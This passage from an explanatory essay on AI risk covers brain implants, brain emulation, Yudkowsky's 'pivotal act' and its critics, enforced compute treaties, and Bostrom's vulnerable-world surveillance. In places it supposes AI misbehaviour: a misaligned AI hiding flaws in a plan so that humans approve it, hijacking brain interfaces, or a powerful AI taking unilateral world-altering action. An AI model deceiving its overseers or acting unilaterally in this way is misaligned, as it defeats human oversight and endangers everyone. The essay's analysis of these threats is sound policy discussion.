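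Software then learns which spikes go with which movements. The participant tries to move a cursor to targets on a screen. Since the computer has the position of each target, it can match the spikes to the direction she is trying to move. In a simple version, it counts the spikes at each electrode over a few hundredths of a second, puts the counts in a list x, and calculates the cursor's velocity as v = Wx, where W is a table of weights fitted during practice. If an electrode's count is highest when she tries to move right, it gets a large weight for rightward movement.

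The weights go out of date as the signals drift, so participants have to keep recalibrating. Neuralink says it has cut recalibration time for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which engineers moved a model from one participant to another and left 99 per cent of its weights unchanged. The transferred model still outperformed the second participant's existing decoder, so some of what the software learns from one brain seems to apply to another, at least for movement.

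### What patients have done with implants

By late November 2026, more than 30 people had received Neuralink's implant, up from 21 in January. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has now allowed the company to begin a *pivotal trial*, which is meant to produce the main evidence for deciding whether to approve a device. The participants will have ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The implant remains unapproved. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company's announcement didn't specify how many people will take part or for how long.

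Participants use the implant to control computers, phones and robotic arms. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's announcements, reports that some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and that one man has fed himself with a robotic arm.

Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The participant clicks on highlighted squares in a grid of N squares, and the usual formula is:

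rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

Neuralink's record is 11.32 bits per second. On a grid of 900 squares, that would be about 69 clicks a minute with no mistakes. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second as typical for an able-bodied person with a mouse. In *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), Łysoń gives the previous implant record as 10.39 and warns that these are the company's own figures and hard to compare with other people's.

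Academic researchers have shown at least as much for speech. In June 2026 a team at the University of California, Davis published two years of results from one man with ALS, who used his implant every day without researchers present. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that the implant turned his attempts to speak into words with 99 per cent accuracy and allowed him to work full time. Neuralink's competitors are trying different hardware. Synchron passes its electrodes through a vein to avoid opening the skull. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* describes a device with 421 electrodes, which surgeons inserted and removed within ten minutes during an epilepsy operation in its first human test. *From Brain Waves to Words* describes Meta's attempt to decode typed text without surgery.

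In the weeks after Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant, some of its threads pulled out of his brain. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reports that this reduced both the number of working electrodes and the speed of his cursor. Musk later said that 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working. In the second patient, 39 per cent worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says that its fixes then improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that no one has had a serious adverse event caused by the device. Too few people have received the implant to rule out rare harms. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) lists bleeding, infection, scarring and brain damage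 among the known risks of implanted electrodes.

These risks are harder to justify for someone who can already use her hands. Before his operation, Arbaugh tapped at a screen with a stick held in his mouth. The implant restored an ability he had lost, while a healthy person would be having brain surgery to move a cursor perhaps 13 to 42 per cent faster than she could with a mouse. Erler and Müller point out that the line between restoration and enhancement isn't perfectly clear, because controlling a machine by thought is a new power even when it is meant to replace a lost one. But a new way of doing something most people can already do would not help anyone keep up with AI.

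Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded and OpenAI helped fund, has more general ambitions. It launched in January 2026 with the mission of bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximise human ability, agency and experience. It hopes to reach many more neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. It wants to restore lost abilities and expand what people can create with AI. These stated aims do not include protecting people from a misaligned AI.

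### Would people have anything faster to say?

Connecting brains directly to computers will make communication much faster only if people can think of what to express faster than they can type or say it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, questions this by estimating how much information people express when they do something fast and well. A typist who manages 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so she produces about 10 bits per second. Their estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second to a few tens, although the senses take in something like a billion. If the limit lies in the brain and not in the fingers, bypassing the fingers won't help much. Zheng and Meister suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant,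 since they predicted that he would communicate with a computer through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Skilled typing, as estimated by Zheng and Meister | 10 |
| Able-bodied use of a mouse, as reported by Tesla North | 8–10 |
| Typing 40 words a minute by implant, at one bit per letter | about 3 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.32 |
| Paradromics' device in pre-clinical tests | more than 200 |

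Neuralink's record is very close to the prediction but doesn't prove it, because the limit could lie in the implant, which records from a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons. The Paradromics figure shows that hardware can carry far more than 10 bits per second. But the company got that figure by playing tones to sheep and decoding from their brains which tones they had heard. The sheep weren't trying to communicate, so the test doesn't show that a person has 200 bits per second of decisions to send.

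The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the estimate leaves out the brain's work in keeping the body balanced and moving over uneven ground, which takes far more information than typing does. They are probably right about the brain as a whole, but it's hard to see why an AI would need to know how someone keeps her balance.

A better reply is that words convey some thoughts poorly. An architect may have a building in mind that would take an hour to describe, and perhaps an implant could read the image directly. Zheng and Meister doubt that such images contain as much as they seem to, since people who feel that they see a whole scene in detail can often report very little of it. Another reply, from Musk, is that people rarely reach their top speed, and that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. An implant could also pick up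 reactions that nobody would bother to type, such as surprise or unease at what an AI had just done. That might be useful even if nobody thought any faster.

### Why would a faster link make AI safe?

Musk has suggested that making the link between humans and machines a thousand times faster would help align AI with humanity's collective will, and that even a benign AI might get bored waiting for us to finish a sentence. Better information about what people want could help an AI that was already trying to serve them, but a misaligned AI might understand our wishes perfectly well and not care about them.

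A faster link between brain and computer might do little to help people supervise AI. Suppose a system writes a 50-page plan in a minute and submits it for approval. A careful reader needs at least an hour, mostly to understand the plan and look for flaws. The faster link would save her only a fraction of a second when she sends her answer. If the AI has hidden a flaw well, she will approve the plan even with a very good implant.

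Implants might at least let people compete with AI, so that it never gained a decisive advantage, but this would stop working if AI improved until the human had little to add. That happened in chess, where teams of humans and computers were once stronger than computers alone, and it could happen wherever the human is the slow partner. In October 2026 Neuralink demonstrated a feature for a patient who has lost his speech. He thinks "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an AI agent called Grok carries it out on his computer. According to Tesla Mag, the company presents this as a first illustration of what a faster link would allow. The feature is wonderful for a man who can't speak, but everyone else can already ask Grok to do things, and sending the request through an implant doesn't make the agent more trustworthy.

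A link that also writes to the brain could make matters worse. Erler and Müller warn that a malicious third party might hijack an interface, and a misaligned superintelligence would be exceptionally capable of doing so. They also note that Musk gives little detail about how merging would make people superhuman. That leaves a gap in step 3 of the argument from extreme stakes, the claim that the measure lowers the risk. Faster links might keep some people useful at work for longer, but they do very little about an AI that doesn't share human aims.

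### Adding to what the brain can do

An implant that made people better at thinking would be a stronger candidate, since better thinkers might help to solve alignment. But Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements, which improve a person's own abilities, from tools, which do the work for them. A calculator is a tool because it gives us the right answer without making us better at arithmetic. An implant that passes hard questions to an AI is also a tool, even though it sits inside the skull.

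Nobody has shown how to do that on a useful scale. Decoding movement works partly because engineers know which movement the participant is attempting at each moment, so they can label the brain recordings. They have no comparable way to label a half-formed idea that later becomes a proof. Writing such an idea into a brain would be harder still. Researchers have improved memory in a few epilepsy patients by stimulating the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. This is encouraging for people with memory loss, but it is far from making someone a better alignment researcher.

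There may also be a ceiling. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, gives the unaided brain a capacity Φ_H and lets an attached machine add as much processing as we like. Any judgement that has to be the person's own must still pass through her brain, and the flow of information between brain and machine, I_flow, can't exceed what the brain can handle:

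I_flow ≤ Φ_H

Past a certain point, a better machine does more of the thinking without helping the person do more. Kitamura concludes that interfaces alone can't keep up with AI. The model assumes this ceiling instead of measuring it and treats mental capacity as a single number, so we can't use it to work out how far away the ceiling is. It does clarify that defenders of cognitive implants have to show that the combined system can get cleverer while the human part still decides what it does.

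### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would avoid the ceiling by moving the whole person into the machine. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how it might work in a 2008 roadmap. The process has roughly four stages.

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
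2. **Map.** Software traces every neuron through the images and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. People correct its mistakes.
3. **Model.** Researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how the connections change with experience.
4. **Run.** A computer calculates the activity moment by moment and connects the emulation to a real or simulated body.

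Researchers have gone furthest with small animals. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model in which every neuron is the same simple unit, firing when its combined input passes a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on living flies largely agreed. The result is impressive for so crude a model, but the model reproduces only a few reflexes, can't learn, and falls short of being a copy of a particular fly. In 2025 another large collaboration mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, a small fraction of one per cent of its brain.

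A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, but size may not be the main difficulty. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and still have no emulation that reproduces everything it does. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes, and an emulated researcher would need those details to be right.

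Some advocates of uploading researchers hope the uploads could solve alignment before anyone builds a dangerous AI. An emulation of a kind and brilliant person would start with her values, so it would be "pre-aligned" in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. It could also be copied and run faster than a brain. A hundred copies at ten times human speed would do a thousand researcher-years of thinking every year, though they would still have to wait for experiments and would all share the original's blind spots. Whoever owned the computers could also edit the copies or put them to work on building AI.

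Research on emulation might also bring the danger forward, because people building AI could use detailed knowledge of how brains compute before anyone had copied a whole human brain. Emulation is therefore a poor plan unless AI development is halted for a long time. It could be worth pursuing during such a halt, but no one can yet say whether it would take thirty years or three hundred.

### Would the person survive?

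The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person could survive merging with AI. In a 2019 article in the *Financial Times*, she warned that it could be suicide for the human mind. Many supporters of uploading think of the mind as a pattern, like a program, that can move from one machine to another. Schneider replies that a program can run on two machines at once. If a clinic scanned Alice's brain and started two emulations, they would be two different people, so they couldn't both be Alice, and neither would have a better claim than the other. It would also be odd if Alice's survival as one emulation depended on nobody starting a second in another room.

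Replacing a brain bit by bit seems less alarming because it never creates a copy that exists alongside the original person. David Chalmers thinks this gradual process might well preserve the person. Schneider answers that we don't know whether artificial parts can support consciousness. If they can't, a patient might gradually lose consciousness while the computer kept reporting that nothing was wrong.

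These puzzles about identity matter less for solving alignment than they seem to, because an emulation that thought and cared as Alice did could do her research whether or not it was Alice. They matter a great deal to Alice herself, whose brain would be sliced up to make the emulation. They also matter to Altman's argument, because he recommended merging as a way for humans to survive. If Schneider is right, we might all die in uploading and leave behind successors with our memories.

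### Enhancing people or replacing them

Some philosophers think we should refuse the change even if people would survive it. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar defended *species-relativism*, the view that our values depend on the kind of creature we are. On this view, we value human friendship and human achievement, so we have no reason to want the experiences of a being that has outgrown them. Agar also argued that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's, and that even if they were kind, the rest of us would be ruled by people we couldn't understand.

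Agar objected that dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, and that this gives us no reason to adopt their values. IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* records Bostrom's reply that a value can depend on human dispositions even if we could enjoy it only after becoming posthuman. Bostrom accepts that a posthuman's valuing something doesn't make it valuable. He claims only that some posthuman goods might be ones we would care about if we could appreciate them. That seems right, but someone who can't yet appreciate these goods has to take them on trust, which is a weak basis for an irreversible change.

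Torres accepts technologies that improve human life, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, but rejects uploading because it would replace human life by turning people into a new, digital species. Torres is also sure that the very rich would keep everyone else from merging. That prediction about their motives is unproven, but a technology that needs brain surgery would certainly reach some people long before others. The worry about replacement is harder to dismiss because of how supporters of merging talk. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The post is ambiguous, but *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took it to mean that AI should replace us. If they were right, Musk no longer treats merging as a way to keep humans from being replaced.

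James Hughes, a sociologist whom Agar criticised in the book, has disagreed with him for fifteen years. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, argues that the danger Agar described is real but comes from superintelligent machines, which may arrive all at once, serve the companies that own them, and be opaque even to their makers. In his view, enhanced humans would arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy to slow her ageing is still someone's daughter, and she still votes and pays taxes. Hughes thinks any boundary between human and posthuman is arbitrary, since we already have vaccines, eyeglasses and cochlear implants.

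The last point proves less than Hughes needs. Day and night are different even though no particular minute separates them, and a series of small, harmless steps could likewise end with people who have as little in common with us as Agar feared. Hughes's better argument is that a society which takes the steps slowly can see where they lead and change course. This argument is a good defence of implants for dementia, and probably of modest enhancements for healthy people.

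Hughes's argument for accepting gradual enhancement doesn't extend to emulations. A hundred copies of one person thinking at ten times human speed wouldn't arrive one at a time, and they would hardly live with the rest of us in the "rough equality" that Hughes expects of anyone who joins the moral community. By his standards, they look more like the machines he wants to admit with great caution. Enhancement is acceptable to Hughes because it is slow, but that also makes it nearly useless against an AI that might arrive in ten years.

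## Stopping dangerous AI by decisive action or by force of law

Enhancing people takes decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI development would have to stop in the meantime. It is much less clear who could stop it, and Yudkowsky has given two answers. In 2022 he argued that the first group to build a very powerful AI it could control would have to use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Since 2023 he has urged governments to stop AI development through a treaty they are willing to enforce with military force.

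### Why one careful developer would not be enough

Yudkowsky gave the first answer in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to kill everyone. Even if the most careful company builds an AGI, aligns it and harms nobody, less careful companies can still build their own. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If each of the five independently had a one-in-five chance of making the fatal mistake, the chance that at least one would make it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. An agreement among the big companies to hold back would only delay the danger, because chips and algorithms keep improving and ever smaller groups could eventually build AGI themselves.

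Yudkowsky argues that building an AI too weak to be dangerous wouldn't help either, because it wouldn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. A careful developer would have to use its AI to take a single large action that prevented anyone else from destroying the world, which he calls a *pivotal act*.

Many people have hoped for a weak pivotal act, one that a harmless AI could perform. Yudkowsky thinks there are none, because if a task were that easy, people could presumably do it now. An AI able to do what people can't, against the wishes of capable opponents, could also do a great deal of harm. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which is safe only while its designers' precautions work.

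This step is weaker than it looks. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biochemist could, and nobody fears that it will take over the world. So a tool can be superhuman at one task without being generally dangerous. Yudkowsky needs the narrower claim that no such tool would get rival companies and governments to stop. That claim may be true, but it is partly about politics.

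His usual example of a pivotal act was "burn all GPUs", often quoted as "melt all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips companies use to train AI. He said he didn't advocate burning them and that aligning an AI to do it would be needlessly difficult. He offered the example as a mild overestimate of how powerful a pivotal act would have to be. He expected every real candidate to be politically unacceptable, so he chose one he could honestly disown. The example served mainly to test alignment proposals. In his view, a method that couldn't make an AI safe enough to trust with a task of about that size didn't address the real problem.

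Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a pivotal AI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the alternative was near-certain death for all eight billion, and on that assumption the choice makes sense. But for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, or 400 million expected deaths, an AI with a 45 per cent chance of killing a billion people would be worse than doing nothing.

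### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were also using the term for events that secure a good outcome or make one drastically more likely. The entry's definition is deliberately narrow because a researcher seeking a grant could otherwise argue that almost anything is relevant, for instance that driverless lorries cause unemployment, which makes countries more hostile and so makes an AI arms race harder to prevent.

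It illustrates the idea with a deck of cards in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. Someone keeps dealing until an ace appears. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent red is pivotal. A card that slows the dealing by 1 per cent isn't, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent.

By this standard, raising human intelligence can be a pivotal act only if the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than anyone alive. Arbital's list of things that don't count includes an expensive and unreliable gain of 5 IQ points, about what embryo selection now offers. Copying fifty researchers into a computer and running them 10,000 times faster would count, because they could check their work while everyone else was still racing to build AI.

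The metaphor makes small improvements look less valuable than they are. Thirty cards that each improved the odds by one percentage point would do more than most people could hope to achieve with one dramatic act. Defenders of the term reply that vague plans often don't add up to safety, however many there are. That is a fair warning, but someone who wants to take many small steps can also say where they are supposed to lead.

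### Does planning a pivotal act make things worse?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause extinction, and that one project probably will if the world lets them all continue. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he rejected the conclusion that the first group to build a safe AGI should shut the others down by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously held that view, and many more who joked about it ambiguously.

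Much of Critch's case is about what happens long before anyone acts. A company with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions will find it hard to work with them. As the staff grows, they will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Some will leave and tell people about it, and competitors who learn that the company may one day attack their property will become frightened and race harder. If the company does get a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it at once, before someone can stop them. They might also be wrong that it is safe. (The more groups there are that would act alone, the likelier it is that one of them misjudges, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.)

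Critch illustrated the point about hiring in a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). A chief executive who employs people willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good has to wonder whether they might do the same to him.

Critch also thought the argument for a pivotal act was fallacious, because even if somebody has to stop the other projects, it doesn't follow that the company has to. On the way to AGI, the company will probably develop surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. They can then help to regulate everyone. Critch was even willing for humanity to develop ways of shutting down hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AI developers planning to hold that power themselves.

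He proposed replacing the single act with a *pivotal process*, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system", in which computers everywhere become much more secure and a network of devices can switch off machines that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but if many countries each designed, approved and installed their own part, no one would have to change the whole world at once, and people would have less reason to panic.

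Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the global system, how they would monitor every computer, what violence they would use against countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure they would stay friendly to their citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary. Another commenter asked what a system based in the United States would do about a suspected rogue AI in China. Sharing a power among many institutions makes it harder for any one of them to abuse, but this may make little difference to the people it is used against.

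Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a different objection. He distinguished a project less likely to *cause* a disaster from one less likely to be *followed* by a disaster. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but many more people suffered because there were too few tests. Similarly, a careful AI project that has to consult dozens of institutions may do no harm itself but still lose to a reckless one. Bensinger also worried that a plan with many parts is harder to check for mistakes. He welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but didn't want people to treat talk of pivotal acts as villainous. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need such an act should want people to have thought about it carefully beforehand.

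Bensinger seems right that people should be free to discuss the subject. His argument is less convincing as a defence of planning an act, because it assumes the reckless rival's speed is fixed, while Critch claims that the plan itself makes rivals faster and more reckless. A secret plan would frighten rivals less, at least until it leaked, but it would also get less of the criticism that Bensinger wants.

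Critch assumed that good evidence would persuade governments. The pessimists' best answer may be one reader's reply that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Telling people that the United Nations should act doesn't help them if they have already tried and failed to interest it.

### Would it take a single act at all?

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published their reactions to Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They accepted much of it, including that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. The need for a pivotal act was among the claims they most disagreed with. They agreed that someone has to end the period of acute danger, but not that this requires sudden, unilateral action by a few people.

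They gave several reasons in their comments. One researcher thought a strategy that people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another thought an AGI would be better used to explain the risks, improve regulation or advance alignment. This researcher also thought Yudkowsky had the politics backwards in imagining a tiny group saving the world, since it is a tiny group that wants to build the dangerous system and most of the world would rather they didn't.

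The eight were more divided over whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI. One thought that an agreement among Western laboratories alone might gain enough time. They all worked for a company that builds AI, which gave them some reason to prefer solutions that let the work continue. But several of them wanted more research on how to cooperate to avoid unaligned AGI, which their employer's interests don't obviously explain.

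Much of the dispute depends on how much warning people will get. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that he expected people to see problems coming. He accepts some risk that methods that worked before might fail once AI becomes able to take over. But he thinks researchers can already practise on the underlying difficulties, such as how to supervise a system more capable than themselves. Critch's process has a chance only if governments get clear evidence in time to act before a disaster, as they would if Shah is right.

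### A treaty backed by force

In March 2023 several prominent people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* that six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He considered an exception for AI trained only on biology, but was ready to drop it if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the limit as training algorithms became more efficient.

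The article became notorious for arguing that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other countries should fear a violation of the ban more than a war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". It also argued that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation by the other country. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He argued that countries should announce well in advance what they would attack, since states had blundered into both world wars because others had not made this clear. He also said that he didn't expect anyone to adopt the policy, and that it was the last resort after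 twenty years of looking for something better.

When asked on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive, with a food supply, to keep the species going, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post, worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike, but he has not withdrawn the proposal to strike data centres.

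Readers also disagreed about whether the proposal made sense for anyone less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. A rough calculation helps. Let s be the chance that a particular data centre would lead to human extinction, w the chance that a strike would remove that danger for good, n the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war, and d the share of humanity that would die in the war. Counting only people now alive, the strike saves lives in expectation if

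s × w > n × d

Suppose the war would kill half of humanity and the strike has a one-in-five chance (w) of permanently removing the danger. If s is 99 per cent, the strike lowers expected deaths as long as n is below about 40 per cent. If s is 10 per cent, n has to be below 4 per cent, and few people would be confident of that after bombing a nuclear power. People discuss w far less than s, but it matters just as much, since a country can rebuild a data centre, perhaps underground. A credible threat may make the strike unnecessary, but the threat is credible only if governments would really accept the risk.

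Yudkowsky gave Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent for striking a country outside an agreement. The precedent is awkward because Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Israel had not, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Some historians, notably Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, have argued that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons programme. If they are right, w was low even for an attack that went well.

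### What the draft agreement would do

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, published a detailed draft of the idea as a proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China. As Yudkowsky summarised it in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), governments would collect the expensive specialised chips in a limited number of data centres and permit their use only under international supervision. He admitted that this was an appeal to force, but to lawful force, meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

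| | *TIME* article, 2023 | MIRI draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No large training runs; a ceiling on computing that falls over time | No training above 10^24 operations; monitoring from 10^22; restrictions on research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Inspection | Governments track GPU sales and gather intelligence; no inspectorate specified | An international technical body, helped by states' own intelligence |
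| Trigger for enforcement | Evidence that a country is building a forbidden GPU cluster | Credible evidence of forbidden training or research |
| Non-signatories | Liable to attack if they build one | No supply of AI chips; liable to sanctions, sabotage or, at the extreme, force if they pursue superintelligence |

The limit of 10^24 operations is about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The draft would therefore stop much more than superintelligence, although people could keep using existing models. The draft sets the limit low because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take.

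Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and keep it in a monitored building. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so someone with 16 of them in a basement would need

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds

to reach the limit, or about two years. That makes small-scale cheating slow. But a government that hid a hundred such groups, 1,600 chips in all, could in principle do the same work in a week if it could link them efficiently. Companies have sold millions of AI chips, and the inspectors would start without a complete list of where they are.

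Better algorithms are a harder problem. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, a system that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the limit in about seven years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although a few researchers are much harder to find than a data centre. Inspectors could interview people, protect whistleblowers and watch where known experts work, but these methods may not be enough to enforce an agreement for thirty years.

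Yudkowsky thinks a treaty is the only outcome worth much. He told the *New York Times*, as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". Kraus (2025), who reviewed his book with Soares in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is less sure. Kraus points out that the two writers expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI able to kill everyone, but they don't make clear why. If abilities grow more gradually, each generation of AI might help make the next one safe, and milder rules could achieve much of what a total halt would. Kraus adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. That is a good reason to build the means of inspection now, which would be useful under milder rules too, but it is not enough to justify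 bombing anyone.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states may restrain one another even without a treaty. They reason that if one state raced towards superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either succeed and dominate them or lose control and endanger everyone. The rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the great powers.

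To avoid leaving deterrence to chance, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell one another in advance how they would escalate, that companies build data centres away from cities, and that rivals get some view of each other's projects. Unlike Yudkowsky, it doesn't call for AI development to stop. The threat of sabotage applies to a bid for dominance, and the paper recommends that the United States stay competitive in the meantime.

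The comparison with nuclear deterrence offers limited reassurance, because a state would have to strike first, based on what it believes a rival's computers are doing. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear missile attack is hard to miss. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false, so a state that acted on all of them would mostly be attacking ordinary companies.

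A sabotaged state might well treat the attack as an act of war. Losing a data centre is also far less damaging than losing cities, so the threat of sabotage may not deter a government that thinks superintelligence would permanently decide the contest. Critch's worry about companies applies at least as strongly to states. A state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its most advanced work, which makes intelligence less reliable and false alarms more likely. Inspections would help, but rivals who agree to them have already made progress towards a treaty.

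### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most general argument for stronger control. It compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, but that may be luck. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if anyone could have made them in a kitchen, cities might soon have been destroyed.

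Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, we will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we leave what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, which is roughly the present one, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to somebody. He proposes preventive policing to stop the small groups and stronger global governance to solve the problems of cooperation.

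Policing would have to stop nearly every attempt. Suppose 1,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. If the police stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the annual chance would fall to about 1 per cent, which still adds up to 63 per cent over a century. Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers alert officials to suspicious behaviour. He calculated that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world income. He was describing what a vulnerable world might need, without claiming to know that we live in one, and he acknowledged that surveillance and global government carry grave dangers.

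The gravest danger of global surveillance is tyranny. A government that watches everyone to find terrorists can find its opponents just as easily. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a totalitarian world government would be especially hard to remove, because there would be no freer countries to compare it with. Such a government could be an existential catastrophe by Nick Bostrom's definition, because humanity would have lost its future even though it survived. If global surveillance cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points but created a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, it might not reduce existential risk at all.

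A treaty on AI chips would be much less intrusive, at least at first. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors wouldn't need cameras in anyone's home. But if dangerous AI could be built with fewer chips, governments would have to give up the ban or watch far more people much more closely.

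## Building superintelligence soon despite the danger

A treaty that stopped AI development for decades would also postpone any good that superintelligence could do. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that anyone who wants to halt AI has to count these deaths. He answers Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone now alive will die anyway without it.

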